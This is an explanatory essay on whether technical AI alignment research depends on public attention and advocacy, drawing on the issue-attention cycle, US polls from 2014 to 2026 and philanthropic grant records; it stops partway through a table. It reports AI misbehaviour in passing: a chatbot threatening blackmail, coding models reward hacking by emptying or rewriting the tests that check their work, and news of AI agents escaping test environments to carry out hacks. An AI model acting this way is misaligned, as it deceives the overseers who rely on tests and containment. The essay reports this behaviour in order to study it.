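# Does Technical Alignment Research Depend on Public Attention and Advocacy?

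## What it would mean for alignment research to depend on public attention

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes policy, governance and the training of new people. Philanthropists, governments, AI companies and universities fund it. Public attention to AI and funding for AI safety have both grown since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The growth in attention may have caused the growth in funding from some of these funders but not from others.

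The boundaries of alignment research are unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 13 countries, excludes policy research and still treats alignment as only one of its topics, alongside others such as measuring risks and monitoring systems after release. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists two problems for applicants for alignment grants: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Many data sets count only AI safety as a whole, so a figure for "safety" may include a lot of policy work and little alignment research.

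When alignment fails, researchers call the system misaligned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", though nobody had intended it to.

Work on reward hacking is a more routine example of alignment research. Developers train coding models by having them write programs, running tests on those programs, and rewarding the model when the tests pass. The model can also earn the reward by tampering with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In the experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a loophole let the model overwrite the function that tested its work. It sometimes emptied the function so that nothing could fail. It also hard-coded the answers to a few cases and checked only those, or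 wrote wrong tests to match its own wrong solution. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested remedies for the same problem. One was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a detector caught the model cheating. As the penalty grew, the hacking rate of one small open model fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on a coding benchmark outside its training, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. Removing every example of cheating from the data for an earlier stage of training worked better and kept hacking near zero. Both remedies require a way to tell, during training, when the model has cheated.

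A company that sells a coding assistant has every reason to fix this, whatever the newspapers are writing about.

### How attention could reach each payer

Public salience is how much attention the public, the press and politicians give an issue at a given time, as distinct from their opinion of it. For example, pollution largely dropped off the lists of "biggest" problems that Americans named to pollsters, while support for environmental protection held up, according to Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*. Advocacy is organised effort to change public opinion or policy, for instance through open letters, campaigns and lobbying.

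Philanthropists don't need voters or customers, so the path from attention to their money is narrow. Someone rich reads something or meets someone, and decides to give. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, puts the turning point at a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which produced an open letter and, by the database's account, the field's first big donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The conference was advocacy of a sort, but a gathering of specialists is far from mass attention. When there are few donors, one decision can also look like a trend. Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI.

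The path through governments is longer. Voters have to care, politicians have to notice, an agency has to get a budget, and the money has to reach people who do alignment research. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined the link between voters and politicians, using about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI and 1,477 from members of the US Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. A rise in the public's messages predicted a later rise in Congress's, but only for AI in general and for its economic promise, not for ethics, where Schiff classified safety. Schiff warns that such methods give only limited evidence of causation, and several steps still separate a politician's tweet from a research grant.

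One reason to expect that kind of mismatch is Leicht's argument in *Seductive Salience* that once some aspect of AI becomes a big political issue, its politics becomes volatile and follows wider public moods about jobs or large technology companies more than the merits of any policy. If so, a country could argue about AI for years without funding any alignment research.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three incentives for companies to do safety research. A good reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Regulation, or the prospect of it, makes some research necessary for compliance. And some safety research makes the product more useful. Public attention strengthens the first two incentives, but usefulness can motivate research without it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's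 answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, started as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to work on "model organisms" (small, deliberately built examples of AI deception, for study), on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or on designs that are safe from the start. If public attention affects company research at all, it should matter more for topics like these, which do little for sales. The analysis leaves out what founders and employees believe, though, and reducing large-scale AI risk was an important motive for all three companies when they began.

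Universities support alignment research with salaries, doctoral places and professors' time, often using money from one of the other funders. Public attention can affect them indirectly, through those grants, or directly, when students arrive wanting to work on AI risk. Academic habits also influence what universities study. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, suits universities because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to papers.

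These funders sometimes act together. *The Alignment Project*, a UK AI Security Institute fund that began in 2025, pools support from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and from philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The UK government said in its press release that solving alignment would remove lack of trust as a barrier to AI adoption and keep Britain competitive, and that safety had to keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities. These reasons are mostly commercial and technical, though trust is harder to classify because it is a commercial need that consists of public opinion.

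### Money, people, topics and survival

"Depends on attention" could mean that public attention affects how much funding alignment research gets, how many people do it, what they work on, or whether any of this lasts once attention fades. The answer may differ for each.

Funding and the supply of researchers can easily grow at different rates. A large grant can sit unspent, and many graduates can seek work in the field in a year when it has no jobs. Both are also hard to measure consistently. Grant records usually date a grant by its commitment year, when the funder recorded it, although the recipient may spend it over several years. Staff counts are most comparable in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time researchers count as one.

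Research topics can thrive after their original backers have moved on. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists the last separate event for reward modelling (training a separate model to predict which outputs people prefer) in 2017, but papers on it continued to 2025 under the name RLHF. By then it was standard practice among people who would not have said they worked on safety. Someone who followed only the dedicated field, meaning the organisations and funders whose stated purpose is AI safety, would have thought that work on the topic had ended.

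Survival is hard to define, because an institution can outlast one of its funding programmes. The British institute behind the Alignment Project began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It still funds alignment, but that particular fund has at least paused. The institute had told applicants to expect it to reopen in summer 2026, and now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

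### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how attention fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay about American concern for the environment. Downs thought that public alarm about most domestic problems follows a regular rise into excitement and decline into boredom, more than it follows the problems themselves. The cycle has five stages:

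1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually far worse at this point than they will be when it does.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events wake the public up. Downs's example is the American riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened and also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon if it tries.
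3. **Realising the cost.** It becomes clear that a solution would be expensive and that many people gain from things as they are. Cars cause smog, and millions of Americans wanted their cars.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged. Others find the subject threatening and push it away, or are simply bored. Usually a newer issue is reaching its own moment of discovery and takes over the news.
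5. **Post-problem.** The issue goes into a long limbo with occasional revivals.

What matters most here is a remark about the last stage. The limbo is not a return to the beginning, Downs says, because the period of excitement may have left new institutions and programmes behind, and these "almost always persist". The example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty and which was still running in 1972, on far less money than the task required. (It was a slightly unlucky choice. Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981.)

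An attention cycle is a rise in public attention followed by a decline, whether or not anybody has solved the problem. Downs thought that only some issues go through one, and that these tend to hurt a minority, to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack lasting excitement. AI misalignment fits the first two conditions fairly well, because few people have suffered from it so far, while companies and their users gain from fast development. The third is more doubtful, because new models come out every few months. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of an advocacy think tank, describes the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as opening "a brief window of attention" among policymakers. An issue that keeps getting such windows might go through many small cycles instead of the one large cycle Downs expected.

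### Do institutions outlast the peak?

Downs relied on observation and had no counts. Peters and Hogwood (1985) collected counts for *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They used the US government's official manual to code all 2,071 changes in federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. They classed each change as an *initiation* (a new body), a *succession* (the replacement of an existing body with another for similar problems or the same clientele) or a *termination* (the closure of a body without a replacement), and sorted the changes by policy area and decade. To measure public attention, they used 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and found twelve of their policy areas among the answers.

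Most areas had a clear peak decade. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the twelve areas, a decade later in four, and before public concern only in social welfare. This is roughly what we would expect if governments respond to attention. The match was looser when counting only new bodies, which peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, the decade after in four and the decade before in three. Decades are also a coarse measure, since a response that came nine years late could count as simultaneous and one that came a few months late could fall in the next decade.

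Peters and Hogwood report that activity in five policy areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, and conclude that activity falls after the peak but not back to where it started. However, their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which inflates the later counts. Yearly rates calculated from their table show the pattern in some areas but not others. Transport, one of the five, had about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and 1.8 after it. Housing, which is not among the five but also peaked early enough to test, went from about 2.3 to 1.5. In defence and welfare, the rate roughly doubled or more.

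The finding about successions may be more useful. In commerce, successions made up 38 percent of changes in the 1930s, when the government was founding bodies quickly, and 76 percent in the 1940s. Governments that lose their initial enthusiasm tend to merge or replace the bodies they have built rather than close them. The renaming of the British institute looks like a mild case of this. An organisation can therefore carry on for decades while its original subject drops out of its work, and a count of organisations would not detect that.

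Peters and Hogwood preferred organisations to budgets as a sign of political interest because budgets often change through inertia. Likewise, a research budget that keeps growing after news coverage stops may only be following a plan from an earlier year.

### Rival explanations

Suppose that attention and alignment funding do rise together. There are at least five explanations, and they make different predictions.

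| Explanation | What moves first | If attention rises with no advance in AI | If attention falls while AI keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drives research | Attention, then money after a delay | Money rises | Money falls |
| AI progress drives both | A new capability, then attention and money in either order | Little change | Money holds or keeps rising |
| A few donors' wealth and convictions | A fortune made or lost, or a donor's change of mind | Little change | Depends on the donors |
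| Commercial need | Sales, product failures, customers' demands | Little change | Money holds where it improves products |
| Attention causes a lasting step-up | Attention, then money after a delay | Money rises | Money stays near its new level |

Public attention and alignment research could rise together because of a common cause, which would make attention look like the cause of the research. AI progress is the obvious candidate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of AI as a public issue in Sweden, cites earlier work finding that news coverage in several countries spiked with major AI breakthroughs and with policy debates. The breakthroughs would worry a well-informed funder even if no newspaper mentioned them. The policy debates are harder to separate from advocacy, since advocates help to start them.

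The lasting step-up applies Downs's fifth stage to research, with money or staff rising with attention and not falling back when it fades. Contracts, doctoral programmes and institutes with staff to keep could plausibly sustain the higher level. This explanation is the easiest to confuse with the others, because money and staff would also hold up after attention faded if AI progress were driving them.

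Several explanations can be true at once, for different funders or different years. In November 2022, two of them pushed funding in opposite directions. ChatGPT set off an enormous rise in attention, while the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, taking with it a fund that, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, had given $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August of that year. Total funding around that date shows only the combined effect. Research can also increase attention, as when a laboratory publishes an alarming experiment and reporters write about it. And a funder might deliberately spend more when attention is low. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Policy Is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* recommends this, arguing that alignment research is the better use of money while the public is looking elsewhere and politicians gain little from safety policy. If enough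 donors took that advice, funding would rise as attention fell.

### A correlation with nothing behind it

In this invented example, public attention is the number of articles a newspaper publishes on AI each month, and alignment funding is in millions of dollars a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
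| Funding ($ million) | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 | 49 | 49 | 51 | 51 |

At the start of year 5 a company releases a far more capable model, and journalists write about it. The funders, who do not read the newspaper in this scenario, study the model's technical documentation and decide that alignment has become urgent.

The usual measure of how closely two series move together is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. To get it, take each year's distance from the average (30 articles, $35 million), multiply the two distances and add up the products, which gives 2,400. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together:

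*r* = 2,400 / √(3,232 × 1,808) ≈ 0.99

A correlation of 0.99 is about as strong as correlations get, but this one comes entirely from the only event in the eight years. Within years 1 to 4 the correlation is exactly zero, as it is within years 5 to 8. Forty more articles a month would bring in no money, although a campaigner might expect about $30 million from the slope of 0.74 across all eight years.

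Real data will rarely be this clear, but a fall in coverage while AI keeps improving would help separate the explanations. Suppose coverage drops to 10 articles a month in year 9 while the models continue to improve. If funding depends on continued attention, it should fall towards $20 million. If AI progress was driving both attention and funding, funding should stay around $50 million. But it should also stay there if the earlier attention caused a lasting increase in funding. Funding of about $50 million in year 9 would therefore rule out the first explanation without distinguishing between the other two.

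Distinguishing the step-up explanation from the common cause requires a different kind of case, in which attention rises without AI progress or progress happens without attention. For example, a boardroom scandal might put AI back on the front pages in year 10 without any change in what the models can do. Funding should then climb again under the step-up explanation and stay the same under the common cause. A real advance that the public ignored would also work, and there may have been one. Tech Policy Press observed that OpenAI's o3 model made important progress on tests of PhD-level reasoning but got relatively little coverage. If funders gave more after o3 anyway, the headlines were probably not the reason.

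## How public attention to AI risk has risen and fallen

Around the US midterm elections of November 2026, several pollsters asked voters how much AI mattered to them. The results ranged from under 0.5 percent to 56 percent.

| Poll | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote (free choice) | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
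| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all the options |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US today | 3% picked AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor AI and data centres were in your vote | 56% said crucial or major |

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the New York Times and Reuters figures, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the figure from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports the NBC figure. The figures don't contradict each other. In the first three polls, respondents weighed AI against the economy, and more chose the economy. The NBC poll asked about AI directly. Someone angry about an electricity bill could honestly name the cost of living in one poll and call data centres a major factor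 in another.

So before anyone compares attention with research money, it matters a lot which measure they pick.

### What the measures miss

"Most important problem" polls come closest to measuring public salience, because people have to choose among problems. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Peters and Hogwood used the same series. Gallup's published results have no category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which got 1 percent in April 2026 and less than 0.5 percent in each of the other six months from January to July. Half a percent of 1,200 people is six people, so the poll could not reliably detect mentions doubling or halving. Worries about AI may also be counted in other categories, such as unemployment (1 to 3 percent) or the cost of living (8 to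 15 percent). This measure shows no peak in attention to AI by the summer of 2026.

Polls of concern measure opinion more than salience, because respondents can say they worry about everything at once, but they detect changes that the Gallup question is too coarse to show. Since 2021, the polling organisation Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and then stayed roughly level, at 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025.

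Search data is quick and free to collect, but hard to interpret over a long period. Google Trends, the usual source, sets the busiest point in the chosen period to 100 and scales everything else to it, so changes in 2015 are hard to see on a chart that includes the ChatGPT years. Most people who search for "ChatGPT" also presumably want to use it rather than read about its risks. Counts of news articles that mention AI have a similar problem, because they include articles about a chipmaker's share price as well as articles about losing control of AI.

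Counts of AI bills show what politicians are doing, which matters for public budgets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, but these included simple disclosure rules and bans on new data centres as well as requirements for safety testing. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living.

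### 2014 to 2022: a small peak, then a long quiet

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more capable than themselves. Elon Musk recommended it the next month and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 Musk and Hawking were among the signatories of the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference.

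The letter called for research, and its line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" is close to a definition of alignment. No later burst of attention has focused so much on the subject of alignment research. Its size is harder to judge because Pew had not yet started asking its question, so the case for calling it a peak rests on the series of events and the fame of the people involved.

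In the years that followed, AI drew a lot of public attention, but AI risk drew little. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in front of an enormous audience. The millions of Twitter messages about AI that Schiff counted also come from these years. Musk kept giving warnings, including one to a meeting of US governors in July 2017, but they did not make AI risk a lasting political issue. Counting mentions of "AI" would therefore overstate how much attention alignment received in these years.

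### 2023: the peak for loss of control

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 letter, published another letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the same time.

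Pew's jump from 38 to 52 percent falls within this period, but the question was about AI in daily life, so a person worried about cheating in schools counts as much as one worried about extinction. Better evidence that loss of control was central in 2023 comes from people who complained that it was the wrong priority. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the Bletchley agenda as dominated by existential risk and contrasts it with a speech that US vice president Kamala Harris gave in London that week. Harris accepted that such threats were profound, then turned to harms that AI was already causing.

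Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. This closely resembled the hypothetical boardroom scandal that would help test the step-up explanation. But it came at the end of a year full of new models, summits and letters, so any effect on funding would be hard to separate from theirs.

### 2024 and early 2025: politics cools, concern doesn't

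In 2024, election coverage of AI was mostly about fakes. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites fake images of Taylor Swift supporting Donald Trump and robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice that told people not to vote. That September, the governor of California vetoed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.

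The low point for safety in international politics was probably the Paris summit of February 2025. The host had renamed the series the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, J. D. Vance, opened his speech by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its safety institute the same month. The shift away from safety lasted longer in some countries than in others. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's task force on AI strategy recalls being one of only four people out of thirty who were there for safety, while the others had come to talk about growth.

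Pew found the public about as worried in June 2025 as in the summer of 2023, even though governments were talking about AI risk less. Downs's stage of gradual decline therefore describes the politicians of this period better than the public. A cut to a government research budget in 2025 could be a response to this decline in political interest, but it would be hard to attribute to a drop in public concern.

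### Late 2025 to November 2026: the midterms

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes much of the popular debate of 2025 as humans against machines, with each more capable model threatening the jobs of writers, teachers or programmers. That autumn, Wiener and Alex Bores, a New York legislator also known for work on AI safety, announced that they were running for Congress, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

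By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre near them, and 48 percent of all adults opposed it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In September, 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

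Campaigns behaved as if AI could sway voters. According to a count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, ahead of crime. Voters then decided against data centres on 40 of 41 local ballot measures, with the exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Mills reports that they passed 27 measures to restrict or oppose development and rejected 13 pro-development proposals.

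Democrats also won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but how much AI contributed is disputed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The polls that made people choose between issues favour Hashim's view. But a topic can get heavy media coverage without being voters' main reason to vote, and that coverage also matters for salience.

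### What the 2026 concern was about

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, lists three concerns from both parties' campaigns: job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Alignment research is not the main remedy for any of them, except partly for chatbots that behave badly towards children. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* observes that people opposed to AI had been looking for a target and had settled on data centres. In focus groups that Mills describes, people called them "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same *Newsweek* event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Better training methods would not fix that kind of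 loss of control.

Loss of control in the technical sense did come up. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article on that summer's news of swarms of AI agents escaping their test environments and carrying out hacking attacks. Hashim and colleagues mention a Montana campaign advertisement in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This poll is the one most closely related to alignment, but it measured opinion rather than attention, and people can oppose something they rarely think about.

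The share of attention that went to alignment was therefore much smaller in 2026 than in 2015, though the amount may well have been larger. Suppose 80 of 100 articles about AI in one year were about losing control of it, and 500 of 10,000 in a later year. The share of such articles has dropped from 80 to 5 percent, while their number has gone up sixfold. Whether the share or the number matters depends on the funder. A philanthropist needs to come across only one of the 500 articles. A legislator has limited time and a list of demands, so the other 9,500 articles compete with those 500 for attention. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* agrees with Leicht that such competition will probably drown out concerns about the most advanced systems in the coming years. It still argues that safety advocates should stay in the wider coalition against AI companies, because they will need the coalition's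 help in later fights.

WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on chip exports, military uses, cyberattacks, how companies test their models before release, and whether the renamed American safety institute still has the staff and independence to do its work. Hashim thinks a law requiring tests of the most powerful models has become much more likely. If such a law passes, anger about electricity bills will have helped to produce it, even though it would not be about energy costs.

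### Did the letters and campaigns move attention?

Experiments show that warnings can change what people say they worry about. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) had people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. This answers a common objection to the 2023 campaigns, that talk of extinction would distract from real damage. The experiments don't show whether a letter will get into the newspapers or whether people will still be concerned a month later.

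Measuring a letter's effect on coverage would require comparing coverage just before and just after it, in a week when nothing else happened. The pause letter is a poor candidate because it came eight days after GPT-4. An increase in coverage that March could be due to the letter, the model or both, and the letter was itself partly a response to the model. The extinction statement is a slightly better candidate because no comparable release came that week. But it was one of several warnings from insiders that month. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent researchers in AI, had left Google four weeks earlier to speak freely about the risks, and Altman had testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier.

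The 2015 letter is the most plausible example of advocates creating public attention. No product like ChatGPT had just appeared, and the public heard about AI risk mostly through a book, a conference and some famous people. Even then, rapid progress in image recognition and other tasks had helped persuade the experts who signed. New technology may largely determine how much people talk about AI, while advocates have some influence over which aspects of it they discuss. This explanation fits the dates of both episodes, but nobody has tested it properly.

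The 2026 campaigns spent far more and are no easier to interpret. By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from those favouring safety or restrictions. Two of these groups set out to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. In a landslide, though, a group can achieve a perfect record by targeting candidates who were already likely to lose. Hashim and colleagues report that industry groups accused their opponents of taking credit for wins that would have happened anyway. Public opinion also influenced the campaigns, since campaigns choose topics that voters are already angry about. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, says AI executives also reinforced people's anxieties by warning in public about job losses and other risks.

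### Peaks and troughs

The levels in this table are judgements based on the events and polls above, since no single data series covers the whole period. They mainly describe the United States and Britain.

| Dates | Attention to AI in general | Attention to loss of control | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 to January 2015 | Modest rise | Small peak | *Superintelligence*; Musk's and Hawking's warnings; first open letter |
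| February 2015 to October 2022 | Occasional bursts, such as March 2016 | Low | AlphaGo; scattered warnings |
| November 2022 to November 2023 | Steep rise | High from March 2023 | ChatGPT; GPT-4; pause letter; extinction statement; Bletchley; OpenAI's board crisis |
| 2024 to mid-2025 | High; public concern flat at about 50% | Political trough, lowest around February 2025 | Election fakes; California veto; Paris summit |
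| Autumn 2025 to November 2026 | Highest yet in US elections | Rising, but a small share of the total | Fears about jobs and bills; escaped agents, summer 2026; data-centre votes; midterms |

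## Philanthropic grant records

Until 2023, private donors provided nearly all of the dedicated field's recorded funding, and most of it came from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation, Good Ventures, funds grants that Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) recommends. Philanthropic spending on AI safety therefore largely reflects the decisions of a handful of people.

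### How people count the grants

Most estimates of AI safety funding start with the grant lists that funders publish. Each entry gives a recipient, an amount, a date and usually a category. Whoever is counting then decides which grants are for AI safety and adds up the amounts. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, did this for Open Philanthropy and several smaller funds. McAleese counted work on the risks of very advanced AI and left out research on jobs, fairness and disinformation.

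Trace, a database run by the funding platform Manifund, is much broader. It tracks about $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003. Its makers fill gaps with estimates and label them, but some are very rough. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the main funders, reports that Trace itemises only 9 percent of the $47 million total it lists for one pooled fund that pays for urgent projects.

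The counts differ widely, even for one funder in one year. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, a figure that covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training programmes and organisations that bring people into the field).

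Late posting probably explains part of that gap. In autumn 2026, Manifund counted $287 million of grants dated 2026 on the two relevant public lists, though Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone. Its staff also change old entries. The 2025 total on one list fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

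Other grants are missing altogether, including the funder's largest for AI safety, $160 million to a research organisation called Resolution. The lists also usually leave out money that Coefficient Giving directs on behalf of other donors. Its chief executive, Berger (2025), warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this second omission meant the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture". The omission matters more each year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes.

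Grant categories also make the records harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's heading "potential risks from advanced AI" covers both alignment research and think tanks, but it listed its $2 million grant in 2022 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, under the growth of the effective altruism movement. Some money also passes through two funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about half the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, so McAleese subtracted those transfers to avoid counting them twice.

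Estimates made at the time can differ greatly from later records. In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said the field had grown quickly since *Superintelligence* and estimated that year's spending at about $9 million. Open Philanthropy alone now lists $43.2 million in grants for that year. Most of the difference is its $30 million grant to OpenAI.

### Open Philanthropy's annual totals

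No single source covers every year, so this table combines several. The figures for 2015 to 2017 and for 2021 are the annual totals in the 323-event database. Figures marked with an asterisk cover all the funders in an earlier version of McAleese's data, though Open Philanthropy gave most of the money. The 2022 figure is the sum of the AI risk entries in Open Philanthropy's list, and the 2023 figure is McAleese's. The figures from 2024 onward are the funder's own.

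| Year | $ million | Notable items |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | All to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | 6.6 | $5.6 million to a Berkeley research centre |
| 2017 | 43.2 | $30 million to OpenAI |
| 2018 | about 4* | |
| 2019 | about 64* | $55 million to the think tank CSET |
| 2020 | about 20* | |
| 2021 | 81.7 | $38.9 million to CSET; $12 million to the Berkeley centre |
| 2022 | about 72 | $10.7 million to the research laboratory Redwood Research |
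| 2023 | about 46 | |
| 2024 | 168 | $63.6 million in McAleese's count |
| 2025 | 351 | $324 million or $409 million on public lists, depending on which funds count |
| 2026 | over 1,000 (expected) | $160 million to Resolution |

Part of the jump from 2023 to 2024 comes from a change in source. If the older totals miss as much as McAleese's 2024 figure did, the true numbers for 2022 and 2023 could be much higher.

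Before that break, the series trends loosely upward. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the totals for 2015 to 2021, using 107 grants. The totals rose by about $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars, with a correlation of 0.65, so time accounts for only about 42 percent of the variation. The typical size of a grant showed almost no trend. A few very large grants caused most of the poor fit.

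### Is the 2021 peak real?

The 2021 figure looks like strong evidence against attention as a cause. The public paid little attention to AI risk that year, yet the recorded total was the highest so far. In 2023, when attention surged, the total was just over half as large.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is a policy institute. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a grant of $55 million over five years to start it. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million over three years and filed that grant too under risks from advanced AI.

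The 323-event database labels the $81.7 million for 2021 as technical safety funding, but that total almost certainly includes the $38.9 million CSET grant from August. The database's separate 2021 figure for governance is only $3.6 million, far too small to include the grant. The 2019 technical safety total of about $64 million also makes sense only if it includes the earlier CSET grant. Without the August grant, the 2021 total is $42.8 million, slightly less than in 2017.

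The 2017 peak overstates that year's funding because Open Philanthropy recorded the whole OpenAI grant in one year but promised it as $10 million a year for three years. Similarly, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) received $11.96 million over five years, according to the funder's text in Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

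Spreading each multi-year grant evenly over its term, instead of counting it all in the award year, lowers the 2017 total from $43.2 million to $23.2 million (43.2 − 30 + 10) and the 2021 total from $81.7 million to $72.1 million (81.7 − 11.96 + 2.39). The 2017 figure includes a third of the $30 million grant, and the 2021 figure includes a fifth of the $11.96 million CHAI grant. The remaining shares count toward later years.

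| Year | As recorded ($ million) | With the OpenAI and CHAI grants spread out | The same, without CSET's two large grants | Attention to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
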